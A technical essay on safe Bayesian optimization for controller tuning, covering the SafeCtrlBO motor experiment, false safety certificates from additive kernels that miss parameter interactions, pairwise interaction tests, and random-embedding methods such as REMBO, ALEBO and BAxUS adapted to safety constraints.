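The hardware test used a permanent magnet synchronous motor, a type common in robot joints and electric vehicles. Its speed controller and two current controllers have two gains each. The objective rewarded a short settling time, a small overshoot and a small remaining speed error. Three thresholds set a minimum performance, a limit on the remaining error, and a limit on the control signal to protect the motor from excessive current. Wang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 trials, starting from the drive's predefined gains.

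| Method | Best score | Overshoot (rad/s) | Settling time (s) | Violations in 500 trials | Thresholds enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gains | 11.7 | 11.79 | 0.301 | – | – |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 0.96 | 0.284 | 39 | 3 |
| Swarm StageOpt | 23.7 | 6.06 | 0.327 | 61 | 3 |
| Swarm SafeOpt | 21.4 | 3.32 | 1.721 | 39 | 3 |
| Line search, descent direction | 14.7 | 1.03 | 0.988 | 4 | 1 |
| Line search, one gain at a time | 13.3 | 9.74 | 0.431 | 1 | 1 |
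| Line search, random direction | 12.2 | 10.75 | 0.477 | 5 | 1 |

SafeCtrlBO found the best controller, and nearly all of its improvement over the initial gains came from lower overshoot. The size of its lead is uncertain. Applying the stated objective formula to the listed settling times, overshoots and errors gives 42.7 for SafeCtrlBO and 34.2 for the swarm StageOpt, instead of the reported 28.8 and 23.7. The top two keep their order, but the swarm SafeOpt drops to 8.9, well below the 26.0 of the initial gains. Perhaps the response curves come from separate measurements, which could explain the mismatch.

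The line-search methods had far fewer recorded violations, but their counts can't be compared with the rest of the column. These methods enforced only the performance threshold, and their counts exclude violations of the other two.

Wang and colleagues divide the thresholds into soft and hard. Most of SafeCtrlBO's 39 violations concerned the minimum performance, which they consider soft because a slow or overshooting response doesn't endanger the motor. They report that the method broke no current, voltage or stability limit. This is a fair defense of the experiment, which also had conventional hardware interlocks as a last protection, but a weaker defense of the certificates, because the algorithm treats the performance threshold like the others and runs a trial only if the lower bound on f clears it.

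The violations also came mainly during expansion, which had 15 trials per run, or 75 in all. If "mainly" means more than half, at least 20 of those 75 trials fell below a threshold that the model had certified they would meet, although the chosen δ of 0.05 allows at most a 5 percent chance of any violation in a whole run. Measurement noise may explain some of them, since a setting just above the threshold can produce a reading just below it. Wang and colleagues say that a fixed β of 2 cannot ensure strict safety.

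### Did the motor test an additive assumption?

On the motor, SafeCtrlBO used an additive kernel with all six interaction orders. The sixth-order term is the ordinary squared-exponential kernel, so the model could represent any interaction among the gains that a model using only that kernel could. The main theoretical argument for additive kernels is that the information gain grows slowly, but this holds only when the interaction order is low.

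With all orders included and equal weights, the sum over groups has a simple closed form:

k(x, x′) = (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂) · … · (1 + z_D) − 1,

where zᵢ is again the one-dimensional kernel value for parameter i. Multiplying out the brackets produces every group once. For the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 from the earlier example it gives 2.42, the same as adding the three orders.

The closed form gives the size of the region that one measurement certifies. In the same favorable case as before, with the kernel scaled so that k(x, x) = 1 and one noiseless measurement of g = 1 with β = 2, the squared-exponential kernel in six dimensions certifies a ball with a radius of 0.47 lengthscales. The radius is 0.67 lengthscales for the all-orders kernel and 1.16 for a first-order kernel, which makes their certified volumes 8 and 216 times as large. Close to a trial, the all-orders kernel in the motor experiment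 therefore behaves much like a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale 1.4 times as long.

Wang and colleagues also gave the speed-loop gains larger kernel variances than the current-loop gains, because they knew the speed loop affects the response most. This knowledge, rather than the kernel's low order, may account for part of the advantage. One could test the effect of low order directly by running the same motor with the kernel cut off at order one, then two, and comparing the scores and violations.

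The all-orders kernel was also slow, taking 13.1 seconds to choose a trial, compared with 0.2 seconds for a swarm SafeOpt with the same boundary rule and an ordinary kernel. Without the boundary rule, it took 19.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowness to inverting one matrix for each of the kernel's terms, but a Gaussian process needs to invert only the matrix of the summed kernel, and the closed form fills that matrix without listing the terms. The delay hardly mattered on the motor, since each trial took more than four minutes.

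### A gantry and a drone

In a 2025 study, members of the same group had already used additive kernels in a safe search to tune three independent PID loops on a gantry robot, which moves a tool along two axes on overhead beams. PID controllers react to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Wang and colleagues describe the study's evidence for convergence as only empirical and its comparison with other methods as limited. An additive model suits independent loops because the gains of one loop influence the others less than in a cascade.

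Such results are hard to compare across machines because each team mostly chooses its own machine, objective and thresholds, and configures the competing methods itself. Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmark problems for control a significant gap, and they have begun a small public suite, TuneControl, to fill it.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, used the existing simulation suite Safe Control Gym to tune nine PID gains of a quadrotor that had to fly a figure eight in a vertical plane. The performance score penalized flights that ended early, usually because the drone hit the edge of the simulated space, and a negative score counted as unsafe.

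With nine gains, the full additive kernel has 511 terms, so the team used data to choose which orders to include. They first flew 36 settings spread evenly over the parameter range. For each order from one to nine, they then computed how well a kernel of that order alone fit the 36 scores, with a penalty for complexity. They averaged the result over 1,000 random approximations of the kernel matrix. Orders two, three and four had the lowest error. Finally, they used a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to pick the most useful terms within those orders.

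The selected kernel reached a score of 81.1 after about 80 trials, while a line search had reached 68.6 after 200. A kernel with orders one and nine, a common default, stayed below 80 for all 150 trials. The choice of orders affected performance, although the candidates had similar errors on the data, with order five's error only 0.5 percent higher than order four's.

There is less evidence on safety. Zheng and colleagues report that their method tried no unsafe setting after the first 20 trials, but those 20 may have included unsafe ones. The 36 preliminary flights had no safety certificate. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real drone, flights spread evenly over the parameter range would include the unstable controllers that a safe search is meant to avoid.

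Selecting the kernel this way also violates the confidence theorem's requirement that the kernel be fixed before any measurement. Here the same noisy scores determine both the kernel and its predictions. Unlucky errors in those scores can make a wrong kernel look good and also push its lower bounds too high. The δ in the theorem doesn't account for using the scores twice.

A small correction fixes part of this problem. There are 84 ways to choose three orders out of nine. If the engineer lists them in advance and applies the theorem to each with δ/84 in place of δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the intervals are valid for every listed kernel whose function space contains g with norm at most B. In the first section's example, with B = 2 and δ = 0.01, this raises β only from 2.72 to 2.78. Picking individual terms with a random forest adds many more candidates, so the correction is larger.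 No such correction helps if the selected kernel leaves out an interaction that g contains.

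## What happens when parameters interact in a way the additive model leaves out?

Take a safety function of two parameters, each running from 0 to 1:

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 2x₁x₂.

Raising either parameter alone from the safe seed (0, 0) changes nothing, because the product stays zero. Raising both to 1 gives g = −1, which is unsafe. Now suppose the engineer models g with a first-order additive kernel and runs trials at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All three are safe and all three measure 1. Every function of the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) satisfies the corner identity

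g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) − g(0, 0),

so the model predicts 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at the unsafe corner. If the measurements have no noise, the standard deviation there is zero, and the algorithm certifies the corner however large β is. If the objective f rises with both parameters, the corner is also where the optimizer will want to go.

### More trials along the axes make it worse

The right-hand side of the identity combines three noisy measurements, so its error has three times the noise variance. The Gaussian process weights the measurements at least as well as the identity does, so its variance at the corner is at most three times the noise variance. The table assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1, two equally weighted terms with lengthscale 0.2, and measurements that average exactly 1.

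| Trials at each of the three settings | Predicted g(1, 1) | Standard deviation | Lower bound with β = 2 | True g(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.170 | 0.64 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.055 | 0.89 | −1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.97 | −1 |

The certificate is still wrong with the theoretical β. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, even the largest information gain that 300 such trials could provide gives a β of only 5.7, and the lower bound is still 0.90. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to functions in the kernel's function space, because g lies outside that space.

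Spreading the trials out along the two axes doesn't help either, because the function equals 1 everywhere on them and the data look constant. A method that learns the groups from data, such as the Gibbs sampler of Rolland and colleagues, would have no evidence from these trials that x₁ and x₂ belong in the same group.

A dense kernel, which has a single term involving all the parameters, leaves the value at the corner uncertain. With the ordinary squared-exponential kernel and a lengthscale of 0.2, the corner is five lengthscales from the nearest trial, so the standard deviation there is almost 1 and the lower bound with β = 2 is about −2. Even with a lengthscale of 1, three noiseless trials leave a standard deviation of 0.63 and a lower bound of −0.42. Any number of further trials along the axes would leave the standard deviation at 0.63. The uncertainty remains because the dense kernel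 allows for a product term. The trials provide no better information about the product with this kernel than with the additive one, because the product is zero at every trial.

### A redundant trial, according to the model

Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling*, derived this identity for additive Gaussian processes and pointed out that the predicted variance can be zero at an untried setting. They also noted that the kernel matrix has no inverse if the trials include all four corners of a rectangle. *Additive Kernels for Gaussian Process Modeling* (2011) explains that this happens because the matrix's fourth column is the second plus the third minus the first.

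Their remedy is to drop trials until no such relationship remains, which loses no information if the function is additive. That suits their purpose of approximating computationally demanding simulations with as few runs as possible. In a safe search, dropping the fourth corner would be a mistake, because it is the only one of the four that can reveal the interaction. An engineer also can't count on a numerical failure as a warning, because the usual formulas add the noise variance to the diagonal of the matrix, which makes it invertible again.

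Average accuracy also gives little warning that an additive model is missing an important interaction. Durrande and colleagues tested their additive model on Sobol's g-function, a product over all the parameters, tuned so that its additive part accounts for 75 percent of its variance. The model was more accurate than a standard Gaussian process on randomly placed test points. The additive part of 1 − 2x₁x₂ accounts for even more of its variance, 86 percent over the whole square, yet 15 percent of the square is unsafe.

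The closest first-order function, 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, is within 0.5 of g everywhere and is correctly negative at (1, 1). The model fitted to the axes is off by 2 there, and any numerical allowance for model error would have to cover that gap. The model's error therefore depends on where the trials are as well as on how far g is from additive, and a cautious search that varies one parameter at a time puts them in the worst possible place.

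### The same inference that saves trials

We can't remove the false certificate and keep the fast learning, because both come from using the corner identity to infer untested values. A first-order model needs only 91 noiseless trials for a grid of 10 billion settings because applying the identity repeatedly gives the values at all the other settings. The machine has never run those combinations, and the certificate for (1, 1) rests on one of these inferred values.

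Duvenaud and colleagues find additive structure attractive because a model that captures it can "confidently extrapolate to unseen combinations of features". Their training data formed an L, similar to trials along two axes, and the model correctly predicted a distant peak because the function was a sum. Adding a product term that is close to zero on the L would barely have changed the training data, so the model would have predicted nearly the same peak with the same confidence.

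If the standard deviation at the untried corner is near zero, the model has ruled out an interaction that no trial has tested. If it is large enough to allow for an interaction, a trial is needed at the corner, or at least near it.

### Interactions one order higher

Including all pairs fixes the two-parameter example and moves the problem up by one order. Let g = 1 − 2x₁x₂x₃. If at least one of the three parameters is at zero, g is 1, so seven of the cube's eight corners measure 1. A second-order model satisfies

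g(1,1,1) = g(1,1,0) + g(1,0,1) + g(0,1,1) − g(1,0,0) − g(0,1,0) − g(0,0,1) + g(0,0,0),

which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The true value is again −1. With one noisy trial at each of the seven corners, the variance of the prediction is at most seven times the noise variance.

More generally, a model of order q has an identity of this kind for every group of q + 1 parameters, with 2^(q+1) − 1 corners on the right-hand side. An interaction that vanishes whenever one of its q + 1 parameters is at its baseline contributes nothing at any of those corners. Trials there cannot reveal the interaction under any model, but a model of order q also rules it out.

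### Two gains on a satellite

Products like these occur in real control problems. Skogestad and Postlethwaite, in *Introduction to Multivariable Control*, a chapter of their textbook, analyze a simplified satellite that spins about one axis while a controller regulates its angular velocity through two channels. Each channel has a gain of 1. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the relative changes in the two gains. The system is stable exactly when 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ is positive and

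1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 101ε₁ε₂ > 0.

They treat ε₁ and ε₂ as actuator errors, but the controller has only two constant gains, so retuning those gains has the same effect.

If only one gain changes, the last term is zero, so that gain can fall almost to zero or rise without limit and the satellite stays stable. But lowering one gain by 10 percent and raising the other by 10 percent makes the left-hand side 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable. Suppose an engineer uses the left-hand side as the safety function g. Making each change separately gives values of 0.9 and 1.1, so a first-order model predicts 0.9 + 1.1 − 1 = 1.0 for the combination, the same value as at the stable starting point.

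Control engineers know this problem well. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, use the same satellite to show that checking one loop at a time can greatly overstate robustness. They calculate that when both gains vary independently, stability is guaranteed only while each stays between 0.905 and 1.105 times its nominal value.

NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a lecture in a workshop on robust control, has an example closer to the motor drive, with a fast inner loop nested in a slower outer one. One of its measures is the phase margin, the extra phase lag a loop can have before it becomes unstable. With an inner bandwidth of 30 radians per second and an outer bandwidth of 5, the guaranteed margin is 63 or 64 degrees for an error at either of two places alone, and 46 degrees for errors at both. Raising the outer bandwidth to 15 reduces the margin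 to 43 or 34 degrees for a single error and 21 degrees for errors at both places.

Wang and colleagues argue for additive kernels in controller tuning because the strongest interactions typically stay within subsets of the gains. Optimizing for a quicker response may well raise the outer gains, which brings the speeds of the two loops closer together. Interactions between the loops could then grow, so the additive approximation could be good at the seed and worse at the settings the search moves toward.

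### Adding higher orders

The most direct fix is to include more interactions in the kernel. The main difficulty is the number of trials this requires, since the Newton–Girard recursion computes the kernel without listing its terms. For ten parameters with ten values each, going from pairs to triples raises the number of noiseless trials from 3,736 to 91,216. For 20 parameters with only two values each, a baseline and a raised one, covering every pair takes 211 trials, every triple 1,351, and every combination 1,048,576.

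The number of interaction orders a model needs depends on the system. When Duvenaud and colleagues fitted a weight to each order on seven data sets, orders one and two together received less than 1 percent of the weight in four of them. On housing prices, the third order alone received 81 percent. High-order terms can also fit simpler functions, so these weights overstate the amount of real high-order interaction. Still, they give little support for routinely stopping at pairwise interactions.

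A model that includes interactions only up to order q cannot rule out an interaction of order q + 1. The motor experiment avoided this problem only by including all six orders.

### Adding a small dense component

Another reply is to keep the low-order kernel and add a dense one with a small weight w:

k = (1 − w)k_additive + w·k_dense.

Duvenaud and colleagues credit Tony Plate with an early model of this type, which had only first-order terms and one term in all the parameters. That last term restores some uncertainty at every untried combination, makes the kernel matrix invertible for distinct trials, and lets trials near a corner correct the prediction there.

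A small weight on the interaction term isn't enough to stop the algorithm from certifying the corner (1, 1) as safe. With w = 0.01, a lengthscale of 0.2 and three noiseless trials, the standard deviation there rises from 0 to 0.20. With β = 2 the lower bound is 0.59, which is high enough to certify the corner. The weight would have to be about 0.06 to prevent this.

The problem here is that β = 2 is too small. The norm formula for additive kernels divides each term's squared norm by its weight, so a term with a small weight can add a lot to the norm. For w = 0.01, any function with the values 1, 1, 1 and −1 at the four corners has a norm of at least 10. For the certificate to hold for such functions, B must therefore be at least 10, and β is never smaller than B. The lower bound at the corner then drops to about −1, and the algorithm correctly avoids that corner.

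But that protection makes the safety test stricter far from past trials. Several lengthscales from every trial, the dense part alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.1, so with β = 10 the interval extends at least 1 in each direction. Only settings with a predicted g of 1 or more can pass there, so the method loses much of the reach that the additive kernel was supposed to provide. Making w smaller doesn't help, because the required B grows to match.

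Durrande and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary trials won't remove this uncertainty soon. They simulated functions that were half additive and half dense, and allowed ten trials per parameter. An additive predictor that treated the dense half as noise still captured the additive trend. The share of variance explained by a predictor based on the dense kernel fell quickly toward zero as the number of parameters grew.

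The dense component is most useful if the engineer can argue that interactions are weak. Suppose the additive part has a norm of at most 2 and the dense part at most 0.1. Then B is about 2.2, the lower bound at the corner is 0.54, and the certificate is valid. The engineer now assumes a limit on the interaction's size instead of assuming that no interaction exists, which is easier to believe. The interaction could still exceed that limit, and trials along the axes cannot show whether it does.

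### Testing the pairs directly

One can also go looking for interactions. Omidvar, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *DG2*, describe an algorithm that does this in order to split large optimization problems into smaller ones. It measures how much a step in one parameter changes the function, raises a second parameter, and measures the effect of the same step again. If the two changes differ, the parameters interact. For steps of size h from the seed, the difference is

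g(h, h) − g(h, 0) − g(0, h) + g(0, 0),

which is exactly the error in the corner identity. For 1 − 2x₁x₂ it equals −2h².

Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, so testing each pair separately with four evaluations would take 760. Omidvar and colleagues reuse the points that pairs share and need only 211 evaluations: one at the baseline, 20 with a single parameter raised, and 190 with two raised. They prove that no scheme based on this test can use fewer.

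Their functions run on a computer, so the threshold for calling a difference real only has to exceed rounding error. Measurements on a physical machine are much noisier. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference calculated from four measurements has a standard deviation of 0.2. A step of 0.5 produces a difference of −0.5, and two repetitions of each trial are enough to put it more than three standard deviations from zero. A step of 0.1 produces a difference of only −0.02, which takes 900 repetitions to reach three standard deviations. Halving the step multiplies the number of repetitions needed by 16.

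Safety requires small steps, though. The joint trial at (h, h) needs a certificate, and the additive model can't supply one without assuming that the parameters don't interact, which is what the trial is meant to test. From one noiseless trial with g = 1 and β = 2, a dense kernel can certify points up to 0.47 lengthscales away, which allows a joint step of about 0.067 in each parameter when the lengthscale is 0.2. Detecting the interaction at that distance would take roughly 4,600 repetitions. In practice the engineer would have to work outward in stages, which amounts to a two-parameter safe search for each of the 190 pairs.

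The satellite is an easier case because its interaction is strong enough to be detectable well before it becomes dangerous. Lowering one gain by 5 percent and raising the other by 5 percent gives g = 0.75, where the additive model predicts 1, and the system remains stable during the test.

A clear difference proves that two parameters interact, but finding no difference only tells the engineer about the baseline and step tested. A test near the start would miss the interaction in Ziomek and Bou-Ammar's function, which lies in a far corner. Pair tests from a baseline of zero would also find no interaction in 1 − 2x₁x₂x₃, however precise the measurements. Repeating the tests with x₃ at 0.5 would reveal that x₁ and x₂ interact. With 20 parameters, however, the engineer doesn't know which one to move, and each new baseline requires up to 211 more trials.

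## How do random linear embeddings work, and can they carry a safety constraint?

An additive model limits how many parameters can interact. One can instead assume that a function changes along only a few directions in the parameter space, and allow any interaction among those directions. The satellite's safety function would still fit this assumption if its controller had 50 more gains that didn't affect stability. With a random linear embedding, an optimizer can use this structure without finding out which directions matter. It picks a random low-dimensional slice of the parameter space and runs trials only there.

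### Effective dimension

The idea comes from *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter and colleagues, 2013). The paper defines the effective dimension d_e of a function f of D parameters as the dimension of the smallest linear subspace T such that, for every x, f(x) equals f at the orthogonal projection of x onto T. Moving perpendicular to T therefore never changes f.

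The directions in T can combine several parameters, so a function with low effective dimension need not be additive. For example, (x₁ + … + x₁₀)² has effective dimension 1 but has an interaction between every pair of parameters. An additive function also need not have low effective dimension, since x₁² + … + x₁₀² is first-order additive and has effective dimension 10.

### Why a random slice is enough

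REMBO, the algorithm of Wang, Hutter and colleagues, draws a D × d matrix A whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, then searches over y in d dimensions and runs each trial at x = Ay. If d is at least the effective dimension d_e, then with probability 1, for every x there is a y with f(Ay) = f(x).

1. Let Φ be a D × d_e matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span T. The value of f at x depends only on the d_e numbers in Φᵀx.
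2. It is therefore enough to find a y with ΦᵀAy = Φᵀx. This is a system of d_e linear equations in d unknowns, and it has a solution for every x if the matrix ΦᵀA has rank d_e.
3. The entries of ΦᵀA are again independent standard Gaussian numbers, because projecting a standard Gaussian vector onto perpendicular unit vectors produces such numbers.
4. The first d_e columns of ΦᵀA form a square matrix, which lacks full rank only if its determinant is zero. The determinant is a nonzero polynomial in the entries, so its zeros fill no volume, and a Gaussian draw lands on them with probability 0.

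The setting Ay usually differs from x, but only in directions that don't affect f. Suppose f depends only on the third of ten parameters and d = 1, so A is a single column a. Then y = x₃/a₃ sets the third parameter to x₃ and the other nine to the corresponding entries of ay.

REMBO is ordinary Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process over y, apart from the multiplication by A. When only two parameters affected the test function, it did as well with a billion parameters in total as with 25.

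### Settings outside the box

The theorem assumes that a trial can run at any x, but real parameters have limits. Suppose each of the ten parameters above runs from −1 to 1. If a₃ = 0.2 and a₇ = 1.5, reaching x₃ = 1 takes y = 5, which puts x₇ at 7.5. The line reaches x₃ = 1 with every parameter within its limits only if a₃ has the largest absolute value of the ten entries, and the chance of that is one in ten.

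REMBO handles this by clipping, which replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit. It must also choose a bounded region of y to search. Wang, Hutter and colleagues prove that if T lines up with the parameter axes, a ball of radius d_e/ε contains an optimum with probability at least 1 − ε. For d_e = 2 and 90 percent probability, the radius is 20. They considered such a large region wasteful and searched a cube from −√d to √d along each axis. On the two-dimensional test function with d = 2, this cube missed the optimum in 13 of 50 runs. Dividing the trials among four separately drawn matrices reduces the chance that all of them miss to about half a percent.

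Even this smaller cube lies mostly outside the limits. With d = 6, a typical y in it has length about 3.5, so each entry of Ay is Gaussian with standard deviation 3.5 and falls between −1 and 1 with probability 0.23. The chance that all ten parameters do so is about 4 in 10 million. Letham, Calandra and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that with more than two dimensions nearly every point needs clipping. The search then stays almost entirely on the faces of the box. Each face meets the important directions at a different angle, so the function changes at a different rate on each, and a kernel with one fixed lengthscale fits poorly.

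Clipping also sends distant values of y to the same setting. Binois, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2014) point out in *A warped kernel improving robustness in Bayesian optimization via random embeddings* that a search using a kernel based on distances in y then wastes trials on settings the machine has already run. REMBO can instead use a kernel based on distances between the clipped settings. This avoids the repeated trials, but on the faces of the box the kernel has to model a space of up to D dimensions again.

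Their own kernel moves each clipped point before measuring distances. It projects the clipped setting back onto the slice and finds where the line from the center to that projection crosses the surface of the box. It then moves outward from the crossing, along the same line, by the distance between the crossing and the clipped setting. Values of y that produce the same setting share one position, and all positions stay in d dimensions. In 50 repetitions with 25 parameters, six of them important, optimization with this kernel got closer to the optimum than with either of REMBO's kernels.

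### Embeddings that never leave the box

*A Framework for Bayesian Optimization in Embedded Subspaces* (Nayebi, Munteanu and Poloczek, 2019) introduced HeSBO, which changes the matrix so that clipping is unnecessary. HeSBO randomly assigns each parameter to one coordinate of y, with a random sign, so that xᵢ is either y_j or −y_j. If every coordinate of y lies between −1 and 1, so does every parameter.

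The drawback is that two important parameters may share a coordinate and can then no longer move independently. If the important directions are d_e single parameters, they all get separate coordinates with probability

d! / ((d − d_e)! · d^(d_e)).

With six important parameters and 12 coordinates, the chance that no two important parameters share a coordinate is only 22 percent. Sharing a coordinate may do little harm or a lot. For one test function with two important parameters and four coordinates, Letham and colleagues calculated a one-in-eight chance of drawing a slice whose best value falls 16.8 short of the optimum, however long the search continues.

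Their method, ALEBO, keeps a dense random matrix but considers only values of y that keep every parameter within its limits. These limits are linear inequalities in y, which standard optimizers handle easily. The restriction removes the distortion but also cuts off part of the slice, so d has to be larger. With 100 parameters, six of which matter, and an optimum placed at random, a slice with d = 6 almost never contains the optimum within the limits. A slice with d = 12 contains it about half the time, and one with d = 20 nearly always does.

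ALEBO also replaces the usual kernel over y with

k(y, y′) = σ² exp(−(y − y′)ᵀ Γ (y − y′)),

where Γ is a symmetric matrix. This is a Mahalanobis kernel, which allows a different lengthscale along every direction in the slice and not just along the axes. The true Γ depends on the unknown important directions, so ALEBO estimates its d(d + 1)/2 entries from the trials. In a six-dimensional slice with 100 training points, a kernel with one lengthscale per axis learned nothing and predicted the average everywhere, while the Mahalanobis kernel predicted new points accurately. With a single best estimate of Γ, however, the predicted uncertainty was much too small. Letham and colleagues corrected this by averaging over many plausible values of Γ.

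Even with these corrections, embeddings are not always the best choice. On a simulated six-legged robot with 72 gait parameters, ALEBO clearly beat REMBO but lost to CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that fits no model of the function. Letham and colleagues suspect the cause is discontinuities in the function, where a tiny change in the parameters makes the robot fall. A safety function with such jumps would not belong to the function space of any of the usual smooth kernels, so no norm bound B would be valid for it.

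### When nobody knows the effective dimension

All these methods require choosing d before anyone knows d_e. *Increasing the Scope as You Learn* (Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek, 2022) introduces BAxUS, which starts with a small d and then increases it. BAxUS assigns parameters to coordinates as HeSBO does but gives every coordinate nearly the same number of parameters. With 24 parameters, six of them important, and 12 coordinates, equal groups put each important parameter in a different coordinate with probability 44 percent, twice HeSBO's figure. With 20 important parameters, HeSBO needs about 1,000 coordinates for an 80 percent chance of separating them, while BAxUS is certain to separate them once d equals D.

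When progress stalls, BAxUS splits each group and gives the new groups their own coordinates. Each new coordinate starts with the value of the old one, so every past trial still corresponds to the same machine setting and remains usable. BAxUS beat its competitors on a support vector machine with 388 tuning parameters and on two sparse-regression tasks with 300 and 1,000 parameters.

*Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (Qian, Shu and colleagues, 2026) returns to dense Gaussian matrices. Its algorithm, DSEBO, draws one large matrix and starts with only the first five columns. If the best value has not improved for a set number of trials, DSEBO adds columns, up to 100, and extends the earlier points with zeros. The number of columns it adds depends on how much the last expansion helped. In tests with 1,000 and 10,000 parameters and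 500 trials, it found the best solutions on almost all tasks. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that DSEBO cannot stop growing at the effective dimension because it cannot detect when it has reached it.

### A slice through the safe seed

None of these algorithms restricts its trials to safe settings. A safe search has to start at the safe seed x₀, but REMBO's slice passes through the origin and has almost no chance of containing x₀. Running trials at x = x₀ + Ay solves this, since y = 0 then gives x₀. The REMBO theorem still holds, but the system to solve becomes ΦᵀAy = Φᵀ(x − x₀).

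The dimension d must account for the objective and all the safety functions together, because each trial evaluates them at the same setting. Let f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = 1 − x₂², with both parameters between 0 and 3 and the seed at (0, 0). Each function has effective dimension 1, and on the line x₁ = x₂ = y each takes every value it takes in the full square. But g is negative beyond y = 1, so the best safe value of f on the line is 1, while the safe setting (3, 0) gives 3.

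To avoid this loss, d must be at least the combined effective dimension, which is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the important directions of f and of every g. If f has effective dimension 3 and two safety functions have 4 and 5, the combined dimension is at least 5, and it is 12 if they share no directions. Letham and colleagues, who also use one embedding for the objective and its constraints, see no harm in sharing a random matrix. Sharing the matrix is harmless, but d must then be large enough for all the functions, which may be far too large for SafeOpt. A grid with ten values per axis has a trillion points in 12 dimensions.

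If d is large enough and the parameters have no limits, then for every x there is a y at which f and all the safety functions have the same values as at x. A safe path from the seed to x also has a safe counterpart on the slice, because one can solve the same linear equations at each point along the path, so the slice introduces no new unsafe gaps.

Limits on the parameters can undo all of this, especially if the seed sits on the edge of the box. Suppose the conservative controller has every gain at its minimum, so that the seed is a corner. The slice contains another allowed setting only if some y increases all the gains together. By a classical theorem of Wendel on random half-spaces, the probability of this is

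2^(−(D−1)) · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(D − 1, k),

where C(D − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from D − 1. For a four-dimensional slice it is 25 percent with ten gains and 0.2 percent with 20. In the remaining cases the seed is the only setting that the search can ever run. The engineer can prevent this by making all entries of the first column of A positive. The rank argument still works, since it requires only that the random entries have a probability density. But the slice may still miss the best safe setting.

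### The certificate on the slice

The safety certificate turns out to need much less than the search for the optimum does. Let g have norm at most B under a kernel k on the full parameter space. On the slice, define

h(y) = g(x₀ + Ay) and k_A(y, y′) = k(x₀ + Ay, x₀ + Ay′).

The function h has norm at most B under the restricted kernel k_A. To prove this, take any finite list of distinct settings, let v hold the values of g there, and let K be their kernel matrix, which is invertible for the usual kernels. The smallest squared norm of any function with those values is vᵀK⁻¹v, and the squared norm of g is the supremum of this quantity over all finite lists. Since h and k_A give the same v and K on the slice, the squared norm of h is the supremum over only the lists that stay on the slice, so it cannot exceed the squared norm of g.

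Wang, Hutter and colleagues quote an equivalent fact, that the norm of a function on a subset is the smallest norm among its extensions to the whole space. They use it to study how fast REMBO finds good values of f. For safety, it means that Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem applies on the slice with the same B. The confidence width β cannot increase either, because measurements on the slice can be no more informative than the best ones in the full space.

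The proof makes no assumption about effective dimension. If g depends on all D parameters in a complicated way, the slice may contain only poor settings, but the certificates on it remain valid. With the additive kernel, by contrast, the certificates themselves depend on the structural assumption. The proof covers only trials on the slice, so the machine has to run the exact setting x₀ + Ay, not one that matches it only in the directions thought to matter.

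A low effective dimension can make the certificate harder to justify. A safety function that ignores some direction is constant along every line segment in that direction. The function space of the squared-exponential kernel contains no function that keeps a constant nonzero value along a line segment, so no finite B is valid for such a safety function. The Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, avoid this problem on a bounded box, but B can become very large. One example is a product of exponential kernels, the roughest kind of Matérn kernel, with a lengthscale of one fifth of each parameter's range. The constant function 1 then has a norm of 1.9 with one parameter and 525 with ten. Restricting the search to a slice helps because B then has to hold only on that slice. On any straight line through the ten-parameter box, the same constant function has a norm of at most 5.1.

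### Which kernel to use over y

For a squared-exponential kernel on the full space, the restricted kernel follows by substitution. The seed cancels in the difference x − x′ = A(y − y′), which leaves

k_A(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)ᵀ AᵀA (y − y′) / 2ℓ²).

This is a Mahalanobis kernel with Γ = AᵀA/2ℓ². Unlike ALEBO's Γ, this one contains no unknown directions, because the engineer sampled A and assumed ℓ. Estimating Γ from the trials, as ALEBO does, would change the kernel during the search, but the confidence theorem assumes a fixed kernel.

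An isotropic kernel, which treats all directions in y alike, can produce false certificates. Suppose A has two perpendicular columns of lengths 5 and 1, and ℓ = 1. Moving y by 0.4 along the first coordinate then moves the machine by two lengthscales. After one noiseless measurement of g = 1, with β = 2, the correct lower bound at the new point is −1.85. An isotropic kernel with lengthscale 1 in y has a value of 0.92 between the two points, above the 0.894 needed for a certificate, so the algorithm would treat the new point as safe.

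Shortening the isotropic lengthscale to 0.2 makes the kernel valid again but requires a larger B. The proof of a lemma in the appendix by Wang, Hutter and colleagues gives a factor of √5 in this example, so B increases from 2 to about 4.5. A better solution is to replace the columns of A with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same slice. Then AᵀA is the identity matrix, and the ordinary squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ is exactly the restricted kernel, so B stays the same. In BAxUS, the columns are already perpendicular and have equal lengths whenever d divides D, so one suitably scaled lengthscale is enough.

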